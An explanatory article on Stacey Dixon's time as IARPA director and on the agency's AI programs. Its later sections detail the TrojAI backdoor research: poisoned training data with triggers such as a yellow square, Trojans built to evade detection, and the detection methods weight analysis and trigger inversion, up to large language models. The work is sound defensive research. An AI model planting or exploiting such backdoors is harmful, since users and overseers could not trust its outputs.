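# Stacey Dixon's directorship of IARPA and the agency's artificial intelligence research

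## What is IARPA, and what was Dixon's part in it?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is a US government agency that pays universities and companies to do research for the country's intelligence agencies. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. Stacey Dixon, a mechanical engineer by training, was IARPA's deputy director from January 2016 and its director from September 2018 to July 2019. Four IARPA programs of that period dealt with artificial intelligence: Janus (recognizing faces in ordinary photographs and video), DIVA (detecting activities in security footage), TrojAI (finding backdoors hidden in AI systems) and SAILS (protecting the privacy of the data used to train AI systems).

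IARPA opened in 2007. According to IARPA, the intelligence agencies wanted the kind of edge that the Pentagon had long had from its fund for risky research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). IARPA does not run intelligence operations or deploy technology. When research works, an agency such as the CIA has to adopt it for its own use, a step that IARPA calls transition. AI is one of IARPA's many research subjects. In an overview briefing, IARPA (2017) listed more than fifty current and completed programs, on subjects as different as quantum computing, political forecasting and chemical detection.

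### From a pitch to a tested result

Every IARPA program starts with one person's idea. The agency hires program managers from universities, companies and other government bodies for three to five years, about as long as a program lasts, and candidates get the job by pitching a program. In the pitch, they have to answer five questions that the engineer George Heilmeier drew up as director of DARPA. According to IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, candidates must explain what they are trying to do; how people do it now, and with what limitations; what is new in their approach; what difference success would make; and how long the work will take, what it will cost and what its "mid-term and final exams" will be. A current IARPA job notice limits the answers to two pages.

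People struggle with these questions. In *Quantum Leaps*, a 2016 Trajectory Magazine feature on the agency, program manager David Moehring recalled a first attempt. Lisa Porter, the director at the time, told Moehring to get more practice at running programs with milestones, and Moehring got the job only after a better pitch. Rob Rahmer, who rose at IARPA from technical adviser to office director, described a similarly difficult process in *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, an episode of IARPA's podcast. Rahmer tells new managers to look for experts who think the idea is impossible and for others who think somebody is already doing it. The truth usually lies between the two views. Sometimes the search turns up a DARPA program that has already done the work, and IARPA drops the idea. If an idea needs more evidence first, the agency can fund a "seedling", a study of nine to twelve months.

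Once the director has granted a budget, the manager takes the plan to the researchers who might carry it out. IARPA holds a Proposers' Day, a public meeting where the manager presents the aims and planned measurements and teams look for partners. Comments at this stage can still change the program. Burge (2013), in *Janus Proposers' Day*, told the audience it was their "chance to alter the course of events". For TrojAI and SAILS, the agency also published for comment a draft of the broad agency announcement, the document that describes a program and invites proposals. After the final announcement appears, the manager stops meeting potential bidders about it and answers questions only in writing, so that they all get the same information.

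Teams then usually have 45 to 60 days to write their proposals. Expert reviewers, whose names IARPA does not disclose, judge the proposals on scientific merit, the work plan, relevance to the agency's mission, the team's experience and how realistic the costs are. IARPA does not set the number of winners in advance. It generally funds the winning teams, called performers, one year at a time, and funding for later years depends on how well they have done.

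IARPA programs independently test the work of the research teams they fund. In the Janus program, the teams reported their own scores every six months, while a separate government-led team ran their systems and measured them against the program's targets. The intelligence agencies help choose what to measure. Dixon, then deputy director, told Trajectory Magazine that this is how a new capability "translates into something they actually need accomplished". Testing takes about a quarter of a program's budget. The magazine put that share at about $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which implies a total budget of about $10 million a year.

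IARPA bars government agencies, and laboratories with a special relationship to the government, from bidding for its programs because they have access to inside information and government equipment. This leaves them free to serve as testers. IARPA's official page for its *TrojAI* program lists four testing partners, of which three are such laboratories (the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories) and one is a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

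### What the director decides

Program managers are responsible for a program's goals, test criteria and milestones, as well as its procurement and finances, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*. A program needs the director's funding to begin, and every six months the director reviews its progress and decides whether to keep funding it. Jason Matheny, Dixon's predecessor, said that reviewing progress on new programs took up most of the job, according to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). The director also has narrower powers, such as waiving the rule that bars a firm from advising IARPA while competing for its funding.

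The closing of CAUSE, a program Rahmer designed to forecast cyberattacks, shows how the two roles work together. Partway through, the program lost the data on real attacks that it needed to check its forecasts. Some of its scores were also below target. Rahmer recommended closing the program, and Matheny agreed. According to Rahmer, this was unusual because managers tend to fight for their programs even when the data doesn't support them.

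How much of this reaches the director depends on how the agency is organized, which each director has changed to suit their own preferences. Matheny removed the layer of office directors, giving every program manager direct access to the director. Catherine Marsh, who followed Dixon, restored two offices. Dixon therefore seems to have run IARPA without a layer of managers to filter decisions. Rahmer recalled that under this arrangement some matters had to wait until the director could get to them.

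### Why pay outsiders for research that may fail

IARPA buys research from outside because the people it wants mostly work elsewhere. Matheny told Trajectory Magazine that the job's attraction was being able to fund a hundred world-class scientists and engineers, multiplying one researcher's effort by a hundred. Some managers came for the chance to create a research community where none existed. *Partnering with industry, academia to address hard questions* (Thoennes, 2018) reports Dixon's remarks at a defense intelligence conference in August 2018. IARPA had dealt more with the intelligence agencies than with industry, and Dixon wanted to throw "some of our harder questions at them".

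IARPA expects some of its research to fail, because intelligence agencies don't need it for working products they can buy. In 2017 Matheny, then the director, said that about 70 percent of IARPA's work ended in a transfer to an agency, but that the right figure was 50 percent because a higher one meant the problems were too easy. A year earlier, Matheny had estimated that about 20 percent of programs, and as many as half of the separate research efforts, ended without a solution. Those two numbers presumably differ because a program can succeed even if several of its teams drop out. All these figures are Matheny's own estimates, and outsiders cannot check them because the agency's total budget and some of its programs are secret. A transfer also shows only that an agency took the result, not that the result helped.

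The half-yearly reviews and the heavy spending on tests are meant to limit what failures cost and make them hard to hide. Peter Highnam, the director before Matheny, used to warn managers against funding their "pet rocks". Edward Baranoski, who headed one of the agency's offices, said on a slide at the Janus Proposers' Day that "high-risk/high-payoff is not a free pass for stupidity".

### Dixon's route to the job

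Dixon holds a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Stanford and a master's and doctorate in the same subject from the Georgia Institute of Technology. IARPA's staff biography, *Stacey Dixon*, lists the jobs that followed. From 2003 to 2007 Dixon worked for the CIA on assignment to the advanced technology directorate of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites. Dixon then spent three years on the staff of the House intelligence committee and, according to Trajectory Magazine, helped there with the legislative groundwork for IARPA. Dixon next moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite images and maps into intelligence, and handled its relations with Congress before becoming deputy head of its research arm. These jobs gave Dixon more experience in managing research and explaining it to lawmakers than in computer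 science.

As IARPA's deputy director, Dixon came into contact with the AI programs early. *Deep Intermodal Video Analytics* (Adams, 2016), the briefing for DIVA's Proposers' Day, lists Dixon on the agenda to give the overview of the agency. On 14 August 2018, Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, named Dixon to succeed Matheny, whose three-year term was ending (Nextgov, *IARPA Gets a New Director*, 2018). Dixon took over in September.

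Dixon's directorship lasted about ten months. On 9 May 2019 NGA (2019) announced that she would be its next deputy director, and she took up the post in July. ODNI (2019) did not announce Marsh as the new IARPA director until 22 November. In the summer of 2019 IARPA also moved from College Park to Bethesda, both in Maryland, and Rahmer recalled that the longer commute drove away good people. The managers who stayed had to take on the programs of those who left.

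Dixon was principal deputy director of national intelligence, the second-highest post in ODNI, from August 2021 to January 2025, and served as acting director for the last five days. In 2026 Dixon was teaching national intelligence at Georgia Tech.

IARPA's parent office has since shrunk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, announced cuts of nearly half its staff and more than $700 million a year (The Fiscal Times, *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget*, 2025). IARPA is still operating, and in April 2026 it released five new AI programs under its present director, Russell Miller (IARPA, 2026).

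### The four AI programs and their dates

All four programs concern trained models. Such a model is software whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on one example after another, compares each answer with the right one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a system that reads traffic signs, the case described in Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019), these examples, called training data, would be hundreds of images of stop signs and speed limit signs, each labeled with the name of the sign. Whoever controls the training data can therefore influence how the model behaves, and a person cannot determine that behavior just by looking at the finished weights.

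A false positive is an alarm or match that a system reports wrongly. Even a small rate matters when a system makes many comparisons. Janus allowed at most one false match in every 100 comparisons of different people in its first phase, and one in 10,000 in its last. In a search of 10,000 faces, the first rate would give about 100 wrong matches and the last about one. A system can always cut its false positives by reporting less, so Janus also required it to accept 85 percent of the true matches in every phase.

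Most of the program dates come from IARPA's own documents. IARPA's *DIVA* and its TrojAI page give the announcement dates for those two programs. IARPA's *Janus Program Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2013) had been amended twice by 3 December 2013, and Security Magazine took Janus's planned start and length from agency documents. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* covers the SAILS draft, and ExecutiveBiz covers the TrojAI draft and the program's planned length of two years. A dash in the table marks a date that these sources do not establish.

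| Program | Announcement | Start | End | During Dixon's directorship (September 2018 to July 2019) | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | Proposers' Day 13 June 2013; announcement out by 3 December 2013 | April 2014 (planned) | Spring 2018 (planned) | Nothing, if it kept to plan | Burge; IARPA; Security Magazine |
| DIVA | 13 September 2016 | September 2017 | September 2021 (planned) | Already running, and ran throughout | IARPA |
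| TrojAI | Draft open for comment to 4 January 2019; final version 2 May 2019 | After the choice of performers, planned for 1 September 2019 | Planned for two years; ran longer | Draft, Proposers' Day and final announcement | IARPA; ExecutiveBiz |
| SAILS | Draft 11 December 2018; Proposers' Day 26 February 2019 | After February 2019 | — | Draft and Proposers' Day | Intelligence Community News |

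Two of the programs ran longer than planned, or seem to have. SIGNAL's *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors* (2022) still described DIVA as running in May 2022. IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) described TrojAI as current in November 2024, more than five years after the program was announced. IARPA has since published a final report on TrojAI.

TrojAI and SAILS are the two programs that went public under Dixon, with a joint Proposers' Day in February 2019. It is unclear whether Matheny approved them, with Dixon as deputy, or Dixon did as director, because a program's budget is set before it is announced and the drafts came out within about four months of the handover. TrojAI's final announcement appeared one week before NGA named Dixon to the new post. Proposals were due on 25 July 2019, and the Army Research Office, which issued the announcement jointly with IARPA, planned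 to select the winners on 1 September. If that schedule held, Dixon left before any team was chosen to work on TrojAI.

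## What did Dixon say about AI research and trust in AI?

Dixon's public remarks on AI come from a handful of talks and interviews between August 2018 and April 2019, and most are short quotations in news reports. Dixon wanted AI to be fairly tested and understandable to analysts, and thought too few people were working to protect it from tampering.

### Algorithms that analysts can trust

Dixon's most direct comments on trust came in *IARPA's Stacey Dixon on Intelligence Innovation*, an interview on the podcast Intelligence Matters released on 14 August 2018, the day of Dixon's appointment. C4ISRNET, a defense news site, reported Dixon as saying that users would need "algorithms that you trust, algorithms that you understand" and could leave running without concern. Dixon called not knowing how a system had reached its answer "a very uncomfortable place to be in" and proposed an audit trail,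 a record of how a model arrived at its prediction. For a cyberattack forecast, the record might list the forum posts and earlier attacks that raised the estimate, so that an analyst could discard a forecast based on a joke post.

An audit trail can expose bad reasoning, but a forecast can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sensible, so somebody also has to count how often a system is right to learn how far to rely on it. Dixon's wish for audit trails is also in some tension with her wish to leave the system to run, since an analyst who reads every trail is not doing that.

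Dixon raised this problem in the same interview, while discussing IARPA's research on forecasting cyberattacks. Dixon said a tool is not very good if its users keep "chasing down things that really aren't going to happen". A more sensitive tool misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and after enough of those nobody believes it.

Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct warnings. If a forecaster watches 10,000 companies during a week in which hackers attack 100 of them, a sensitive setting might catch 90 of the attacks and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 9,900 companies. A cautious setting might catch 60 and wrongly flag 0.5 percent.

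| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | about 50 | about 55% |

Even a 5 percent error rate makes five out of six alarms wrong. The cautious setting gives analysts alarms that they might believe, but it misses 30 more attacks. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wasted investigation.

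According to C4ISRNET, one model from related research used dark web conversations and experts' social media posts to predict cyberattacks with 84 percent accuracy. A single accuracy figure like this is hard to interpret. In the invented example, a forecaster that never raised an alarm would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 companies, making it 99 percent accurate even though it would miss every attack.

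Eight months later, on 16 April 2019, Dixon spoke at a conference of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry and government association. According to Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019), Dixon still called cyberattack forecasting an "aspirational" goal. IARPA hoped to warn agencies and companies of an imminent attack and perhaps name the attacker. Publicly available information and other unusual sources had so far yielded "some interesting things".

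### Fair tests and the Arab Spring

Dixon also distrusted the way companies sell prediction tools. In *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies*, a Cipher Brief interview from shortly before a conference on 24–26 March 2019, Dixon complained that many organizations rely on "anecdotes or retrospectives". A vendor might claim, for instance, that its product would have predicted the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010. Dixon wanted buyers to find out whether a product works before buying it, and called for common data sets on which they could "compare apples to apples".

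A retrospective claim is weak evidence because the vendor already knows what happened. Its engineers can search the records of 2010 for signals that came before the uprisings and adjust the product until it raises an alarm at the right moment. The vendor can also leave out the false positives, the countries where the same signals appeared and nothing happened. A common data set makes this harder if it includes countries where nothing happened and the vendors have not seen it. An even better test for forecasts is to ask about events that have not happened yet.

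### Forecasts by people and machines

IARPA was already running such a test, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, when Dixon became director. The agency had announced the program in September 2016, according to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. On 18 September 2018, Dixon joined a panel at *The Human Machine Team*, a Defense One event in Washington on AI in intelligence work. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Dixon called the competition "probably the most relevant" of IARPA's projects to the future of human-machine teams. Dixon also mentioned a contest for the public that ran alongside it. The contest offered entrants the same questions and the same stream of human forecasts as the paid teams, according to ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts*.

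Dixon hoped to learn where people forecast better, where machines do, and where the combination beats both. One reason to expect that people would still matter is that statistical models need many similar cases, and there are few similar wars or revolutions. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) points out that an analyst can't observe thousands of versions of the Syrian civil war the way a psychiatrist can observe thousands of patients.

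At the September panel, Dixon said it was too early to discuss results. The main published test ran from April to November 2019, beginning in Dixon's last months as director. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,085 people forecast the answers to 398 questions, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The program's separate test team ran a control group of 538 people, who saw no machine forecasts. The other 547 used SAGE, a system built by a team led by the University of Southern California. SAGE's designers split them at random into three groups. One group saw charts of past figures where these existed, another also saw a machine's forecast, and the third could adjust the machine's settings. The machine was usually a simple statistical model that projected past figures into the future.

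SAGE then combined all the forecasts on a question into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records. For questions with a series of past figures, its best version gave a machine forecast as much weight as eight average people.

The testers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they squared the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), then added up the squares. Somebody who gave a 70 percent chance to an event that then happened would score (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

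SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 against 0.3398 for the best control method, an improvement of about 10 percent. IARPA gives the same figure as the program's main achievement. But the machines seem to have contributed only a small part of the improvement. When Benjamin and colleagues applied SAGE's formula for combining forecasts to the control group's answers alone, they got 31 percent of the improvement. Adding the SAGE users' answers brought this to 97 percent, and adding the machine forecasts themselves supplied the last 3 percent.

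This breakdown may understate how much the machine forecasts helped, because many SAGE users had seen them before answering. On questions where the team's strongest model was available, groups that saw machine forecasts scored 6 percent better than groups that did not, and mixing in the model's forecast added another 2 to 3 percent. None of these separate effects was statistically significant. SAGE's best method also drew on both its own users and the control group, so some of its lead may come from having more people.

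Access to machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. This is relevant to Dixon's remarks about trust, because people often distrust even algorithms that perform well. SAGE's designers let one group adjust the model, partly in the hope of overcoming that distrust, but people hardly used the feature. A half-hour lesson on probability and on when to rely on a model seems to have worked better. Forecasters who took it beat those who did not by about half a standard deviation. Nobody tested the kind of audit trail Dixon had in mind.

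The best machine model and the best human-only method did well on different questions, but even by the end, the team could use a question's features to predict which would do better only slightly more accurately than chance. When the researchers deleted some of the human forecasts at random, as if the same crowd had to cover more questions, the combined forecasts lost less accuracy if they included the machine's. Benjamin and colleagues call the gains in accuracy modest and see the real advantage in answering more questions without more people. The machines in this trial were mostly statistical models working from number series, so the results may not carry over to today's language models, which can also read the news.

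### A map of a mouse's visual cortex

The other project Dixon described on the September panel, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), was less likely to succeed. It aimed to improve AI by copying how the brain recognizes things. Dixon said that a toddler who has seen one picture of a giraffe will recognize a giraffe at the zoo, on a shirt or in a book, while a machine needs a great many pictures. To find out how brains do this, IARPA was paying researchers to map a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Dixon expected that cubic millimeter to contain 100,000 neurons and billions of connections.

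*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made the map. A team at Baylor College of Medicine showed films and artificial patterns to an awake mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons. The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes photographed over about six months. At Princeton, software traced the cells from slice to slice, and people corrected some of its errors. The map contains more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and about half a billion connections. That is fewer connections than Dixon had predicted, but the map is still the largest wiring diagram of a mammal's brain so far, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* (2025).

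Because the researchers knew both how the cells connect and what makes them fire, they could look for rules linking the two. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that neurons that respond to similar features connect more often than their closeness alone would explain. They then trained artificial neural networks, a kind of AI model loosely based on the brain, on a simple sorting task, and similar wiring appeared. Breaking the connections between similar units hurt performance more than breaking connections at random, so the pattern probably helps the networks do the task. It is less obvious what AI designers would gain by copying it, since the networks developed it through ordinary training.

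In another of the 2025 papers, AI helps neuroscience, the reverse of what Dixon described. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an AI model on recordings from eight mice to predict how neurons respond to video. Adapting the model to a new mouse took less than 30 minutes of recordings, while a model built from scratch needed more than an hour to reach the same accuracy. Neuroscientists can now run experiments on a simulated cortex.

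The benefit to AI is harder to find. According to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks*, the program showed in mid-2019, around the time Dixon left, that an algorithm based on neuroscience could outperform the best existing ones. Its final algorithms coped better with noise in difficult images. The result is real but narrow, and IARPA does not report that any of the algorithms learned from a single example as the toddler does. In 2025 John Ngai, the director of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, which helped pay for the work, wrote that the answer to whether AI can improve by learning from the brain was now "closer to 'yes'", but he still described the benefit to AI models as likely to come. Speaking beside Dixon in 2018, Michael Wolmetz of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which supported IARPA on the project, had said that the neuroscience was already groundbreaking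 and that the next question was whether it would lead to groundbreaking machine learning.

### Was nobody else working on AI security?

Dixon raised the security of AI before becoming director. At the defense intelligence conference in Omaha in August 2018, Thoennes reported, Dixon said that people could easily "spoof" algorithms by interfering with their training data, and that agencies often used algorithms whose training data they had not controlled. Two programs followed, TrojAI to detect hidden backdoors and SAILS to protect the privacy of training data. In the March 2019 interview, Dixon said IARPA funded them because AI had vulnerabilities "that we didn't see others in the community investing in".

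Taken broadly, this was no longer true by then. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) covers Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, or GARD, a program that DARPA opened to proposals in late January 2019. GARD was to measure how vulnerable AI models are to attack, including through rigged training data, and to develop defenses that work against many kinds of attack. The field already existed, since DARPA's officials wrote that it was growing pessimistic because defenses might prove much harder to develop than new attacks.

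Dixon's claim holds up better in a narrower sense. IARPA published its draft for TrojAI in December 2018, before DARPA's announcement, so its managers may well have seen a gap when they planned it. By "the community" Dixon may have meant the intelligence agencies, which would exclude DARPA, a Pentagon agency. The programs also had different aims. GARD was meant to develop broad defenses, while TrojAI was meant to check finished models for one kind of attack. At the April 2019 conference Dixon was more careful, saying that these were areas in which IARPA "hadn't seen too much research".

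### Companies, investors and China

IARPA depends on outsiders for data as well as research. Dixon told The Cipher Brief that companies had refused IARPA's requests to share records of attacks on their networks voluntarily, even though it promised that a third party would hold the data. IARPA could not persuade their executives and lawyers. Dixon guessed that companies feared exposing their weaknesses more than they feared the attacks. Without the data, some programs could not start and others had to end early. She named none, but the description fits CAUSE, which Rahmer closed after it lost its data on real attacks.

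Dixon argued that this secrecy harms the companies. Their networks are so interconnected that an intruder in one will probably reach others, and a company that hides a weakness cannot get help with it. Breaches become public anyway, and the company's reputation then suffers. A company's lawyers could reply that sharing mostly benefits others, while the company bears the embarrassment and any lawsuits. Dixon's offer of better defensive tools only partly answers this objection, because the tools would come years later, and only if the research worked.

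In the same answer, Dixon brought up Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google had worked on it, and in April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter saying that the company should stay out of the business of war and asking it to withdraw. Google's managers had assured them that the technology would not launch weapons, but the employees objected that the military could easily use it for such purposes after receiving it. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

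Dixon wanted to help people see that working with the government voluntarily "is not evil" and "does not make you a bad person". This responds to objections to government work in general, but the employees had objected specifically to helping select targets. Dixon then discussed cyberattacks, where a company that cooperates is protecting itself and its customers. Somebody could accept Dixon's argument for sharing attack data and still refuse to work on Maven.

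Dixon was also worried about research funding. At the April conference, Dixon said that the government was no longer the biggest funder of much research, and that venture capital firms could give a startup more money, faster. Startups therefore build what investors will pay for, which may not meet national security needs. Dixon wanted the government to "have a voice in the room" even when it wasn't the biggest funder, but the published remarks contain no detailed plan for achieving this.

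China was another competitor. In the August 2018 podcast, Dixon called billion-dollar Chinese projects in AI and synthetic biology "scary" because investments of that size can change what research gets done. CBS News' *New head of "DARPA for spies" warns* (2018) opened with Dixon's concern that the projects were attracting researchers who would otherwise have stayed in the United States. None of the reports gives the number who had left.

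### Which AI risks Dixon discussed

Most of the AI risks Dixon described in these remarks come from opponents or poor tools. Opponents might tamper with training data or extract private information from a model, while tools might be impossible for analysts to understand or not properly tested. Dixon also warned that AI "could someday do something other than what you wanted it to do", but was referring to the effect of a Trojan, which someone plants deliberately.

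In the published remarks, Dixon did not discuss AI systems developing harmful aims without any attacker, people losing control of very capable systems, or systems making more mistakes about some groups of people than others. On the government's own use of AI, Dixon told The Cipher Brief that civil liberties and privacy protections should guide partnerships, but did not say what those protections should be. The remarks come from short interviews and news reports, so the omissions are not evidence of what Dixon thought about these subjects.

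Dixon raised broader policy questions in a lecture at Georgia Tech on 6 September 2018. Georgia Tech's *IARPA Director Stacey Dixon Gives Talk on Technology Policy and National Intelligence* (2018) lists her questions, including whether public policy lags behind technology and whether researchers foresee that their own work will require new policies, but does not include her answers. A National Archives blog post, *IARPA Director, Leading Program Scientists Tout “Human Machine Team”* (2018), similarly complains that the Defense One panelists later that month talked about what machines could do but hardly discussed how the agencies would have to change to use them. During the questions, a working intelligence analyst asked whether the agencies were ready even for the young analysts now joining them, who had grown up with constantly improving technology.

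## Can a hidden backdoor in an AI model be found?

In April 2019 Dixon explained TrojAI with the example of an attacker who adds training data to teach a model that "a stop sign is actually a speed limit sign", as Federal News Network quoted her. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which all the mislabeled stop signs have a yellow square on them. A model trained on this data classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The hidden behavior is called the Trojan, and the yellow square is its trigger.

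Ordinary testing misses this kind of backdoor. Engineers usually test a model by counting its mistakes on labeled images kept out of training. If none of those images contains the trigger, such as a yellow square, the Trojaned model does as well as a clean one. Attackers therefore choose triggers that are rare in normal use. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

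In Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, Michael Wolmetz said that an APL researcher had trained a backdoor into a copy of a popular image model within hours. The model then classified people wearing the trigger as teddy bears. Wolmetz called the backdoor "completely undetectable, for now".

### Why TrojAI inspected finished models

Dixon spoke of triggers in the training data, but TrojAI's teams looked for Trojans in the finished model, because that is often all a buyer gets. Kiran Karra, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, pointed out that the best models are so expensive to train that people often buy them ready-made. Many others download a published model and adapt it, and a Trojan can survive the adaptation. Developers who train their own models usually take some of the data from elsewhere. None of these people can check every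 example used to train their model.

### How the testers kept score

The program's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that analyze text, find objects in pictures, play simple games or detect malware, and large language models followed in 2024.

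In most rounds, the testers split the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. Research teams received the training set, with labels showing which models had Trojans, and used it to build a detector. They never saw the test set, so they could not examine its models by hand. They submitted their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it on machines cut off from the internet and published the scores.

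A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so it could in principle have tuned its detector to the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to expose such tuning. When NIST checked the image round of February 2021, it found that detectors had often overfitted to the public training models, since they did better on those than on unseen ones. They did not do much better on the secret test set than on the holdout set, so they had not overfitted to the test set.

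Each detector estimated the probability that a model contained a Trojan. NIST at first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so lower scores were better. If the model was clean, a detector that gave a 0.99 probability of a Trojan had assigned only 0.01 to the correct answer and scored 4.6. A detector that gave 0.9 scored 2.3, although it had also wrongly called the model Trojaned. Teams responded by capping their probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them, which did not help them find more Trojans.

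The program later made ROC-AUC its main score. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If a detector gives two Trojaned models 0.95 and 0.6, and two clean models 0.7 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four pairs of Trojaned and clean models correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

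A drawback of the change was that ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector can get a perfect 1.0 without anyone knowing which score should count as an alarm, and a buyer with one model to check needs to know that threshold.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis, the faster of the program's two main detection methods, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. A team at the University of California San Diego explained why this can work. In the last layer of an image classifier, each possible answer has its own row of weights. The model must give the attacker's chosen answer for that answer's normal images and also for any image with the trigger, so the weights in that row tend to have an unusually large sum. A statistical test for outliers can identify the row.

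Most teams used broader measurements: each layer's smallest, largest and average weight, and numbers describing how the layer transforms its input. They trained a simple classifier on these measurements from many models already labeled clean or Trojaned, then applied it to new models. In one malware round, a team from the International Computer Science Institute checked all the models in about ten minutes and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99.

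The method needs many labeled models similar to the suspect one, and it works less well on larger models because they have many spare weights over which a Trojan can be spread thinly. The neurons in a layer can also be reordered without changing what the model does, so two models trained from different random starting points may behave alike but have weights that don't line up. Sorting the weights by size raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit-reading networks. But sorting discards the weights' positions, and in another test it lowered the score for one group of models from a perfect 1.0 to 0.80.

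Even when weight analysis is right, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model contains a Trojan. It doesn't identify the trigger or show what the Trojan does.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backward from the bad behavior to a trigger that could cause it. For image models, the basic search, which an early method called Neural Cleanse made well known, can be written like this:

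minimize over m and p: average of L( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) + λ·‖m‖

Here x is a clean image, p is the pattern on a patch, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The expression in the inner brackets is the image with the patch added. The model f classifies this image, and the loss L is small when the answer is the target t, for example "speed limit sign". The last term grows with the size of the patch, and λ sets how much size matters.

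The search proceeds in steps:

1. Choose a target answer and start with a random patch.
2. Stick the patch on a set of clean images and run the model.
3. Calculate which small changes to the patch would lower the total, make them, and repeat. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. Do the same for every other target answer.
5. Compare the patches. If one answer needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a Trojan.

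A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut search time by 62 to 99 percent by working on whichever target looked most promising instead of searching every target to the end. Object detectors were even harder to scan, because the trigger might affect any object in the picture. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the program allowed only ten minutes. The same team cut this to a few hundred seconds.

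Text models need a different approach because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. The Purdue team replaced each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusted the probabilities instead. It then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to the most likely words. On 3,839 text models, the method had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It works poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer or when triggers look like normal data. Attackers can also design Trojans to evade it, and an Indiana University team working in the program built some that the usual trigger search missed.

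It is less clear whether such evasion succeeds for long. In a 2022 competition run by Mazeika and colleagues, some entrants built Trojans meant to be hard to find, and others tried to detect them. Two of the three established detectors did no better than chance on these Trojans, but the two best detectors entered in the competition scored 100 percent. The networks were small and classified handwritten digits, and the entrants building detectors knew that the Trojans were made by a method from the same competition. A real buyer would not know the method or whether the network contained a Trojan.

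### Results by round

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Models in test set | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | — | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | — | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
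| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | — |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | — | 1.00 |

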